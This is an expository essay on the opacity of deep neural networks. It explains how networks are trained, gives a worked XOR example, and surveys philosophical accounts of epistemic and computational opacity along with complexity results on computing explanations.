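# Two kinds of opacity in deep neural networks and where each comes from

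## How a neural network is trained and run, and why it is called opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use these networks to label photographs, write text and predict the shapes of proteins. They became dominant in computer vision after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the systems behind today's chatbots are also deep neural networks. Philosophers and computer scientists often describe these networks as opaque. A process or system is opaque to someone who does not understand it in a respect that matters to them.

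People may call a neural network opaque because they lack some knowledge about it, or because features of its computation make it hard for anyone to understand. The difficulty may be in explaining the output that a trained network gives for an input, or in explaining the training that produced the network. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact picture of how a network works, though most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition.

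### Parameters, layers and inference

Neural networks consist of small functions called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function of the form σ(w·x + b). The neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight from the list w, adds up the products, adds another number b (the bias), and applies a function σ (the activation function) to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Engineers choose σ before training, and training does not change it. The usual default is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

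In a feedforward network, a simple and very common kind, the neurons form layers, and each neuron takes its inputs from the layer before. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer produces the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep. The number of parameters grows quickly with the size of the layers. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them, and the second layer also has 1,000 biases. Networks for images and language add other kinds of layer, such as the attention layers in the transformers that underlie chatbots, but these also combine fixed operations with adjustable parameters.

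Engineers use the word "inference" for running a trained network on an input. The computer works through the layers in order and returns the result, without changing the parameters.

### A network with nine parameters

The chapter "Deep Feedforward Networks" in *Deep Learning*, the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, includes a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It should compute the "exclusive or" function, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

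A weighted sum alone cannot compute this function. As the second input goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise if the first input is 0 and fall if the first input is 1, and one fixed weight on the second input cannot do both. If error is measured by squared differences, the best a weighted sum plus a bias can do is output 0.5 in all four cases.

One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons is enough:

y = w · max(Wx + b, 0) + c

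Here x is the pair of inputs. W is a two-by-two grid of weights with one row for each hidden neuron, and b holds the two hidden biases. The pair w holds the weights on the hidden neurons' outputs, and c is the output bias. That makes 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 parameters. The textbook's solution sets every entry of W to 1, b to (0, −1), w to (1, −2) and c to 0. The network then gives the following results for the four cases.

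| Input x | Wx | Wx + b | After ReLU | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

ReLU makes a difference only in the first row, where −1 becomes 0. Without it, the whole formula would simplify to 2 minus the sum of the inputs, and the output for (0, 0) would be 2. In larger networks too, extra layers add nothing without a nonlinear function between them, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

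A person can also explain this network's outputs. The first hidden neuron counts the inputs that are 1. The second gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the first neuron's count minus twice the second neuron's value. This explanation covers every possible input and the role of each part of the network.

Petersen and Zech point out that more than one set of weights and biases typically yields the same function. For example, doubling both weights into the first hidden neuron and halving the weight on its output changes three of the nine parameters but leaves the network's outputs the same. One can therefore conclude little from the size of a single weight without looking at the others.

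### Training

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville simply wrote down the nine values. They add that nobody could guess such a solution for a network with billions of parameters. A network that large gets its values from training.

In supervised training, engineers start with examples that each pair an input with the desired output. They give the weights small random starting values and set the biases to zero or slightly above. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, for instance by squaring the difference. The aim is to make the average loss over the examples small.

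For this the computer calculates the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. A method called backpropagation produces the whole list efficiently. Every parameter then moves a little way against its entry:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇J(θ_old)

The letter θ stands for all the parameters together, J for the loss and ∇J for its gradient. The learning rate η is a small positive number that the engineers choose. Gradient descent means repeating this step, often many thousands of times.

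A training step that improves the output for one example can worsen it for others, as the nine-parameter network shows. With w set to (1, −1) and every other value as above, the network is still right in three cases, but the input (1, 1) yields 1 instead of 0, a squared error of 1. One step on that example alone, with η = 0.05, changes all nine parameters. The first row of W falls to (0.9, 0.9) and the second rises to (1.1, 1.1), while b becomes (−0.1, −0.9), w becomes (0.8, −1.1) and c becomes −0.1. The output for (1, 1) is now −0.17, much closer to 0, but the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have dropped from the correct value of 1 to 0.32. The average loss over the four cases falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The description of the hidden neurons as "count" and "both" also no longer quite fits.

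Only one of the nine weights was faulty, but the step adjusted all of them because each had some influence on the error. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this as feedback, in which the current values of all the weights can affect how any one of them changes, and that change affects the next gradient.

A training step based on a single example takes little computation but is erratic. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes such steps as having "a lot of noise" and "not much signal". Steps based on the entire collection are steadier, but each one takes a great deal of computation if the collection is large. The standard compromise is to use a small batch of examples for each step. *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which is to shuffle the data, divide them into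 batches of a chosen size, and update the parameters once per batch. One pass through all the data is called an epoch, so a thousand examples in batches of fifty give twenty updates per epoch. Engineers normally reshuffle the data after each epoch and repeat the process for as many epochs as they have chosen. Training is therefore incremental, with each batch processed by a network that earlier batches have already changed.

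The engineers then test the network on examples that they kept out of training. If it does well, they accept it. Otherwise, they adjust settings such as the learning rate and train it again. They have no general guarantee that gradient descent has reached the lowest possible loss, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that the end point depends on the random starting values. According to the same chapter, even for "exclusive or", gradient descent would usually not find clean whole numbers like those in the worked example.

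### The learning algorithm and the learned one

Training and running a neural network involves two algorithms, and "the algorithm" may refer to either. The first is the learning algorithm, which shuffles the data, computes the loss and its gradient, and updates the parameters. People wrote it, it fits on a page, and much the same version works for photographs and protein data. The second is the trained network, which computes an output from an input. Engineers chose its general layout, but training set its parameters, and nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

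A student can know the training algorithm's update formula by heart and still have no idea how a particular trained network tells cats from dogs. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that people cannot know which high-level rules lead from a network's inputs to its outputs, because those rules took shape during training. The hidden layers matter most here, because the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but contain no targets for the layers in between. Gradient descent can adjust those layers in any way that lowers the loss.

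Other learned procedures are easier to read. A decision tree is a series of nested if-then questions that a program derives from data. For the "exclusive or" task, the tree could be: if the first input is 1, output 1 when the second is 0 and 0 when the second is 1; if the first input is 0, output the second input. Naive Bayes classifies by counting how common each feature is within each class of the training data, then combining these frequencies as if the features were independent within a class. Anyone with the data can recompute its parameters by hand.

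Researchers usually regard small models of both kinds as transparent, regardless of how much they can do. Naive Bayes, for example, fails at "exclusive or", where the right output is 1 only when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Each input is 1 in half of the cases where the right output is 1 and in half of the cases where the right output is 0, so the model gives the two outputs even odds every time.

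### Every number in view

Someone who has a trained network can print its parameters and every intermediate number for a given input, and can check any multiplication by hand. Duede grants that there is a "straightforwardly mathematical sense" in which deep neural networks (DNNs) are fully transparent, since every weight can be inspected and a computer can carry out every calculation. The philosopher Anders Søgaard (2023) writes in *On the opacity of deep neural networks* that "in a sense, DNNs are not opaque at all". Training is open in the same way if the engineers keep a full record of the starting values, the data, the order of the batches and every update.

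The printout would still leave most people's questions unanswered. Søgaard takes the meaning of "opacity" from Jenna Burrell, who wrote in 2016 that people who receive an algorithm's classification rarely have a concrete sense of how or why the inputs led to it. Petersen and Zech say that networks often remain black boxes even to those who know the weights and biases, and they attribute this to the repeated interplay of linear steps and nonlinear activations. Duede says the difficulty is that, in general, nobody can translate the formula of a trained network into statements about the things it makes predictions about. Such a translation was easy to find for the nine-parameter network (count the ones, and subtract two if both inputs are 1), but nobody has one for the outputs of a large language model in general.

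Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often surprised to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Stein and Raidl similarly observe that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learns. The makers of a large network can print every parameter in it and could record every training step that produced those parameters, but they still cannot, in general, explain why it gives the outputs it does or how its training data led to its parameters.

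## Epistemic opacity, or what a person does not know about a process

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the notion of epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) to describe computer simulations, in which a computer works out step by step how a modelled system changes. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called many simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect or verify most of their steps. He had in mind computations that run too fast for people to follow and cases with no explicit algorithm linking the inputs to the outputs.

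Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave a more general definition. The paper came out in print in 2009, and most authors cite it by that year. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, the elements that matter for what someone wants to know about the process. With R for the set of relevant elements:

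P is opaque to X at t ⟺ R contains an element that X does not know at t

The process can be anything that leads from a beginning to a result, such as a simulation run, a mathematical proof or a measurement. For a neural network, running it on an input is one process and training it is another. The definition includes the knower and the time because a process that is opaque to one person now can be clear to someone else, or to the same person later. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In his example, one reader of a proof needs a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include.

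The same paper adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements:

P is essentially opaque to X ⟺ X cannot, given X's nature, know every element of R

A process can meet the stronger definition even if a person could know any single element of it. For example, a person can check any one multiplication in a large computation but may be unable to check them all. The stronger definition also does not refer to a time, because waiting or studying would not help.

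### From simulations to neural networks

Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few new philosophical problems. He answered that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, and that this was new. Before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the steps from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that people lost track of the details. Large research teams had already produced results that no single member fully understood, but Humphreys thought computers were different because even a group of people could not, in practice, reproduce the computation.

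He also saw that a complete record might not help. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know where to look in it for turbulence or temperature.

Humphreys later applied the notion to machine learning. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he and Ramón Alvarado argued in 2017 that some computer representations have features that match no familiar concept in language. By 2021 he was describing deep neural networks as having "representational opacity", and he counted people's ignorance of how training updates a network as part of the problem. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) also move from simulation to machine learning. They quote Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz,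 who wrote in 2022 that people cannot follow a deep neural network's computations within reasonable time, either in training or in use.

Neural networks widened the gap in knowledge. Scientists who run a climate simulation wrote its equations and know what each variable stands for, even if they cannot follow the steps of the computation. With a trained network, researchers cannot follow the steps and often do not know what the numbers stand for.

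### Four test cases

US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder class it as a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and note that its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand. Under Humphreys' definition, the program is opaque to defendants and judges, who do not know its steps, but it need not be opaque to the company's engineers. If the documentation is right, the program is not essentially opaque to anyone, because outsiders could learn its steps if the company published them.

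How opaque the nine-parameter network for "exclusive or" is depends on what a person already knows. Someone who has never read a formula could have the full list of parameters and still not know what the network does with them. An engineer would understand the same list within minutes, and the novice could catch up after a lesson or two. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people also differ in their interests, so they may disagree about which elements are relevant. A judge may want to know which facts about a defendant raised the score, while an engineer may want to know whether the program rounds correctly.

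A computer adds twenty numbers in far less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to follow, but afterwards anyone can read the numbers and the running totals in a log. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to Humphreys' emphasis on speed because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it as soon as it is over. Under the 2009 definition, such a sum is opaque only until someone reads the log, and this brief opacity is not what usually worries people about computers.

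Humphreys wrote in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine every step. He called the need for speed "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area", a passage that Durán (2025) quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Humphreys's point was partly practical, since a weather forecast that takes a million years to compute is useless. But Creel replies that checking a long program line by line could take a person more than a lifetime, regardless of how fast the computer ran it, which would make the number of steps the source of the opacity.

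A person checking one multiplication a second without stopping would need about 32 years to check a billion of them, or 95 years at eight hours a day. If a network uses each of a hundred billion weights once to produce an output, checking that output's multiplications nonstop would take about 3,200 years. A thousand people could divide the billion multiplications and finish in about 35 eight-hour days, but none of them would know more than a thousandth of the steps.

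Even so, a process with many steps is not always opaque. A computer that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion performs about a billion additions, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get the result, 500,000,000,500,000,000, on paper and explain why it is right without knowing each addition. Humphreys accepts this kind of exception. He says that if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations behind a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Whether a billion steps make a process essentially opaque therefore depends on which of them are relevant.

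### Which elements are relevant, and what it means to know them

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the 2009 definition unclear about what it means to know an element and which elements are relevant. To know an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. The kind of process does not settle which elements are relevant, because people study the same process for different purposes. Beisbart argues that tying relevance to each person's purposes does not help, since a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care about it.

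He adds a dilemma about whether to divide a computation into a few large steps or a great many small ones. The large steps are plainly relevant, but a scientist can know their results. There are too many small steps to know, but it is doubtful that each of them matters. For example, nothing is hidden in a network that labels a photograph if the process is described as one step from photograph to label. No one could know every step if it is described as a billion multiplications, but hardly anyone wants to know about any particular one.

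Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat a computation as an argument that leads from premises to a conclusion. They take the relevant elements to be the steps of this justification. A process is opaque to people who lack access to all of these steps and cannot survey them, that is, check them in the time they have. How finely one must divide the steps depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, may treat its work as a single step. A programmer who knows the hardware well and writes a machine-code program to display "hello world" can justify every step, so the program is not opaque to that programmer.

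Beisbart grants that this avoids the dilemma. Knowing a step now means checking that it is correct, and nobody can check all of a large simulation by hand, however one divides it into steps. But he objects that this is a familiar problem under a new name. Programmers have long known that they cannot verify large simulations by hand, which is why they test them on problems with known answers.

The proposal also fits neural networks less well than simulations. Confirming that every step of a simulation is correct shows that the result follows from the equations that scientists chose, whereas confirming every multiplication in an image classifier shows only that its parameters give the output "cat" for a particular photograph. A person who doubts that the photograph shows a cat, or who wonders why the network gave that label, learns very little from the check.

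### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart's main objection is that someone could know every step and still not understand. He imagines a scientist named Susan who knows and has checked all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable is above 1 at some step, and that this variable and two others had certain values one step earlier, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the values had been different, since neither checking the steps nor remembering them gives her that ability.

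If Beisbart is right, knowing every step of a process is not enough to make it transparent. He defines a method's opacity as how difficult it is for average scientists to know and understand why an outcome arose. He assumes that these scientists have set up the method, know the model and its implementation, and have applied the method for the first time. Opacity thus comes in degrees, and it is a disposition of the method to be hard for people to understand, which makes it similar to computational opacity.

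He illustrates the difference between knowing why and understanding why with a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Scientists can know why it gave that figure, because they know the equations and the starting conditions, and tests give them good reason to think the program solves the equations properly. To understand why, they would also have to be able to tell how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would produce 0.32 metres, which is extremely hard.

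Beisbart leaves it to others to establish to what extent machine learning is more opaque than simulation. His account gives a reason to expect that it often is, because climate scientists can start explaining a simulation from equations that people wrote about the climate, while an image classifier has no such equations about cats.

Other authors still require that a person be able to follow the steps, but add a time limit. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Creel discusses, requires that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction "in reasonable time". The time limit deals sensibly with the billion multiplications, without requiring people to keep up with a running machine. It doesn't help with Susan's case, because she has already finished checking. In Beisbart's definition, time is only one of the things that can make understanding difficult.

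Time does enter Beisbart's reply to an obvious objection, that scientists can find out what would have happened by changing the simulation and running it again. He answers that reruns take a lot of computing time. In one test he cites, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours of processor time for each simulated month. At that rate, the 110 years of the sea-level prediction would take 220 days. This reply is weaker for neural networks, because many of them return an output within seconds and researchers can try thousands of altered inputs. His other reply, that people who practise with reruns usually learn the direction of an effect but seldom its size, applies better to neural networks.

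The two definitions classify the earlier cases differently. A simple scoring formula that a company keeps secret is opaque to outsiders in Humphreys' sense but hardly opaque in Beisbart's, because the scientists he has in mind know the formula. The same is true of the nine-parameter network that a novice has trouble with. Humphreys' definition is better for asking who lacks knowledge, and Beisbart's is better for asking what makes the knowledge hard to get.

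### Human limits, instruments and AI assistants

Whether a process is essentially opaque to a person X depends on what is impossible for X "given the nature of X". Durán and Formanek consider several readings of "impossible". If it meant logically impossible, hardly any computation would be essentially opaque, since there is no contradiction in a person doing a trillion sums. A metaphysical reading would need an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible if people cannot do it with their finite time, space and mental powers.

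This leaves the border vague. A person doing one multiplication a second for eight hours a day could finish 100 million in nine and a half years, though probably nobody would. On Greif's reading, a process is essentially opaque to certain knowers as long as they have no realistic way past their limits. Essential opacity is then not a fixed property of the process, which makes the vagueness less troubling.

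Julian Newman, another critic of Humphreys, argued in 2015 that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, and that well-designed programs come in modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides details on purpose, so that programmers need not think about what the hardware is doing. Newman's remedy is of little use for the rule that a network has learned, since no engineer designed that rule in modules.

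A process that is essentially opaque to people might not be essentially opaque to a machine. Humphreys distinguishes science that people do with the help of machines from a possible future science that machines do alone. Beisbart's definition applies only to humans.

The case of a person who works with a machine is less clear. Suppose an AI assistant checks every step of a large computation and reports that all of them are correct. The person may have good evidence for the result but still does not know the steps, so the process is as opaque to that person as before. One could instead count the person and the assistant together as the knower. The philosopher Paul Teller took a similar view in 1980 of the proof that four colours suffice for any map. Mathematicians had used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, and Teller held that they had surveyed these configurations with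 the computer's help. Beisbart mentions the idea of joint knowers and leaves the question open. If one accepts it, better machines reduce essential opacity, even though the human partner may know no more than before.

An assistant can also teach the person something. If it finds and explains the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n, the person can then understand the sum without help. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, warn against expecting this from programs that explain other programs. The explaining program may be as opaque as the one it explains, which would leave the person with no good reason to believe the explanation. The warning applies to explanations that people have to take on trust, such as a coloured map of the areas in an X-ray that supposedly led to a diagnosis, but not to the formula, which anyone can check regardless of where it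 came from.

### Gaps in access and gaps in understanding

Full access to a network means having its parameters, code, data and training history. Understanding the network means being able to say why it gives the outputs it does, or how it came to have its parameters. A person can have one without the other, as Susan's case shows. Several authors have classified kinds of opacity without separating access from understanding.

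Burrell named three forms of opacity in 2016. Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or there may be a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematical optimisation typical of machine learning and the way people reason and find meaning in things. Burrell's remedies are audits, regulation and open-source code for secrecy, education for lack of skill, and, for the mismatch, simpler models that leave out features with no bearing on the result. Durán and Jongsma consider only the mismatch to be directly about algorithmic methods and knowledge. They doubt that auditing the code would help with it, because no auditor can survey the whole algorithm. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly separates users' lack of skill from the number of weights and from opacity that no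 user or developer could overcome even in principle.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from data protection and asks who does not know the reasons for a decision. In shallow opacity, the people affected by the decision do not know them. For example, a bank tells a customer that the system has rejected a credit application but gives no reasons, although the bank could find them out. In standard opacity, which Müller ties to machine learning, the experts do not know the reasons either. He is inconsistent about whether they could find them out. He first describes standard opacity as a limit on what experts can know even after research, but later contrasts deep opacity with opacity that an expert can overcome.

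Deep opacity concerns what analysts might one day learn from a set of data. Organisations have released databases they believed were anonymous, and others have then identified the people in them. Nobody can know what future methods will reveal, or what someone will learn by combining the data with another set. According to Müller, this is true even with perfect expert knowledge. Despite its name, deep opacity is not a more severe form of standard opacity. It also does not fit Humphreys' definition easily, because the analyses have not happened yet and so have no steps to know.

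| Form of opacity | What the person lacks | What full access changes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell) | Code, parameters or data | It ends the secrecy |
| Lack of skill (Burrell) | Training in code and mathematics | Nothing, until the person learns |
| Mismatch with human reasoning (Burrell) | Reasons that a person can follow | Nothing, even for experts |
| Shallow (Müller) | Reasons that the institution has or could find | It ends the opacity for people able to read the material |
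| Standard (Müller) | Reasons that the experts lack too | Nothing, since the experts already have access |
| Deep (Müller) | Knowledge of what future methods could find in the data | Nothing |

Only secrecy and shallow opacity are due to a lack of access, and they often hide another problem. If the bank uses a large neural network, it can give the customer every parameter, and the customer will still not learn why the application failed.

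Lack of skill is hard to classify because it comes from the person, yet full access does not remove it. A novice who has all the numbers in the nine-parameter network still cannot understand it, but this does not show that its computation is hard to understand. Whether something in a computation is hard to understand depends on what remains unexplained by people who have both full access and the skill to use it.

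## Computational opacity, or what in the system resists understanding

Computational opacity is the difficulty in understanding a network that comes from features of its computation. These features cause at least part of the difficulty when people with full access to a network, and the skill to use that access, still cannot explain what it does.

Some authors call it structural opacity, but the word "structural" has two meanings in this literature. For Creel, a program is structurally transparent to people who know how its code carries out its algorithm. Other authors use the word for a lasting property of large networks. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), for example, adopts the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's idea of a "natural opacity" inherent in some deep learning methods. A good map of a program's parts may be all that is needed to make it structurally transparent in Creel's sense,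 but no map would remove natural opacity.

### Creel's three levels

Creel considers only the opacity that remains when a program is not secret and the people studying it are skilled. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

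Climate models often lack functional transparency, even though people wrote them. Each one combines many smaller models, such as those of the atmosphere, the oceans, sea ice and vegetation. Whenever programmers add another, they have to adjust the rest so that the whole still works. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, whose 2010 paper Creel discusses, drew attention to the "kludges" that build up in this way. A kludge is a local fix that programmers add because the model does not work without it. It has no theoretical justification, such as making the clouds more realistic by representing raindrops better.

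Lenhard and Winsberg held that, for some complex climate models, no method could reveal how much each part contributes to the model's successes and failures. Creel agrees that kludges, or ad hoc fixes, make a model opaque and that this opacity is sometimes permanent. In her scheme, kludges mainly reduce functional transparency, because a model can appear to follow a tidy algorithm when kludges have changed that algorithm.

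Scientists can know an algorithm and still lack structural transparency. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, knew what two standard cosmology software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to calculate. When they computed the same statistical function with both packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Run transparency concerns problems that nobody could find by reading the algorithm or the code. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope that hangs from a high-altitude balloon, corrupting its data even if the program is perfect. Creel also counts some discoveries about training data as examples of run transparency. Google researchers repeatedly altered an image of random noise so that an image-recognition network would more strongly classify it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained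 dumbbells with arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

### Where trained networks fall short

Duede argues that deep neural networks fail at the first two levels of this scheme. They lack functional transparency because their rules took shape during training, and they lack structural transparency because people who do not know the rules cannot know how the weights carry them out. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) concludes that without functional transparency, researchers cannot directly establish whether parts of the hidden layers correspond to anything in the world, and without structural transparency, they cannot directly establish how those parts do so.

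*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) agrees about trained networks but considers the training procedure transparent at both levels, since students in a first course often implement backpropagation themselves. This is true of the learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain what the algorithm did in a particular training run.

Duede's first step needs more support than he gives it, because a rule that comes from training can still be knowable. Programs also derive decision trees from data, and people can read a small tree. If gradient descent had found the same nine whole-number parameters as the handwritten "exclusive or" network, the same explanation would apply to both. Creel's wording is more careful. She says that a program generated by machine learning "may fail" to be functionally transparent, because such algorithms are often complex, long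 and unintuitive.

Duede's second step seems to conflict with Creel, who holds that a program can be transparent at any one level but not at the others. She also grants that people can, in a sense, know how the code of a small network carries out its algorithm, because they can trace the response of every neuron. But tracing only shows how the code carries out the multiplications and additions. Duede means the learned rule, such as whatever separates cats from dogs, and nobody can know how the weights carry out a rule without knowing the rule. Creel agrees with him on that point, since she concludes that people do not know how the learned algorithm arrives at its classifications.

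Each of Creel's levels is a kind of knowledge. The levels classify what a person doesn't know, but they don't measure how hard it would be to find out. Computational complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem requires, offers such a measure for some questions about a model.

### Explanation queries

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose to judge how interpretable a type of model is by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model's outputs. These questions, called explanation queries, are precisely stated and concern what the model does with a certain input. The paper assumes full access to the model and, for simplicity, limits each input feature and the output to 0 or 1.

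Suppose a bank uses four features of each loan applicant: a steady job, no missed payments, a guarantor, and an online application. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program computes

score = 2·job + 1·payments + 1·guarantor + 0·online

and approves the loan if the score is at least 2. A job is therefore enough, and an applicant without one needs both a clean payment record and a guarantor. Ana has all four features, and the bank approves her loan.

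One could explain the decision by naming features that settle it. A set S of features is sufficient for an input x if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

M(z) = M(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S

Here M is the model. For Ana, the set {job} is sufficient, because her score would be at least 2 whatever the other features were. The set {payments, guarantor} is also sufficient. The set {guarantor} alone is not sufficient, since an applicant with a guarantor, no job and a missed payment scores at most 1. The smallest sufficient set for Ana is {job}.

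There are other queries about the same decision. One is to find the smallest change that would reverse it. That change involves two features, because Ana would have to lose her job and either her guarantor or her clean record. Another is to fix some features and count how many of the possible inputs the bank would approve. If only the clean payment record is fixed, the other three features have eight possible combinations, and the bank approves six.

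With four features, a person can check everything by hand. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets to consider, and a set that fixes five of them leaves about 34 million combinations of the other 25. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ sets of pixels. No computer can go through them all, so it needs a shortcut, if one exists. Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results for decision trees, for linear models like the bank's, and for networks with hidden layers of ReLU neurons.

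| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most k features that reverses the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these fixed features get the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

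A computer can solve a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. It can find sufficient sets for linear models in polynomial time because each feature contributes separately to the score. The computer ranks the features by how much they support the decision, keeps the top k, and gives the others their least favourable values to check whether the decision still holds. For Ana, the top feature is the job. With everything else at 0, the score is still 2, so one feature is enough.

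NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, one run of a network on a changed input can confirm that changing three features reverses the network's output. Finding such an input can be much harder. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. If a method could solve every case of one of them in polynomial time, then every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time solution (P = NP), which most researchers believe is false.

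A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. For example, a set of features is not sufficient if even one input matches the original input on those features but gets a different output. Showing that the set is sufficient requires ruling out every such input.

The search for a small sufficient set in a multilayer network combines both difficulties. The task is to determine whether there is a set of at most k features that keeps the output the same for all values of the other features. Checking even a correctly guessed set is a coNP-complete problem. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even a computer that could call a solver for any NP problem and get an instant answer would, as far as anyone knows, need exponentially many calls in the worst case. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, and researchers generally consider its hardest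 members harder still.

Multilayer networks are so much harder because they can implement any logical circuit. A ReLU neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is the logical "not". A neuron with n weights of 1 and a bias of −(n − 1) gives 1 only when all n inputs are 1, which is "and". Networks of these neurons can compute any logical formula. If a formula is false when all its variables are 0, the empty set of features is sufficient for the network's output on the all-zero input only if no values make the formula true. A fast general method for checking sufficient sets would therefore determine whether any given formula can be made true, which is a notoriously hard problem in logic.

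The table partly confirms the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, since they are not easier for any query in it. But it does not rank decision trees against linear models, because trees are harder for finding a small sufficient set and easier for counting. The results also do not show that deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer analysis to show a difference between, for example, networks with 6 and 36 layers. That analysis applies to the smallest-change query, restricts the number of digits in the weights, and relies on a further unproved assumption.

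### What makes an explanation hard to compute

Later work has varied the type of model and the kind of explanation to find out where the difficulty comes from. The search for an explanation can still be hard when a person can read the model's rules. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied models with fully visible rules. For a single decision tree, a computer can find a sufficient set with no superfluous features in polynomial time. It starts with all the features and goes through them one by one, dropping each one if the rest remain sufficient. The result depends on the order, and it may not be the smallest sufficient set. In Ana's case, dropping the job first leads to {payments, guarantor}, which has no superfluous feature although a smaller sufficient set exists.

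Ordyniak and colleagues found that even this weaker task is coNP-hard for decision sets, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. A decision set is a set of if-then rules that all give the same output, and the opposite output is the default when no rule applies. The task remains hard even when every rule is short.

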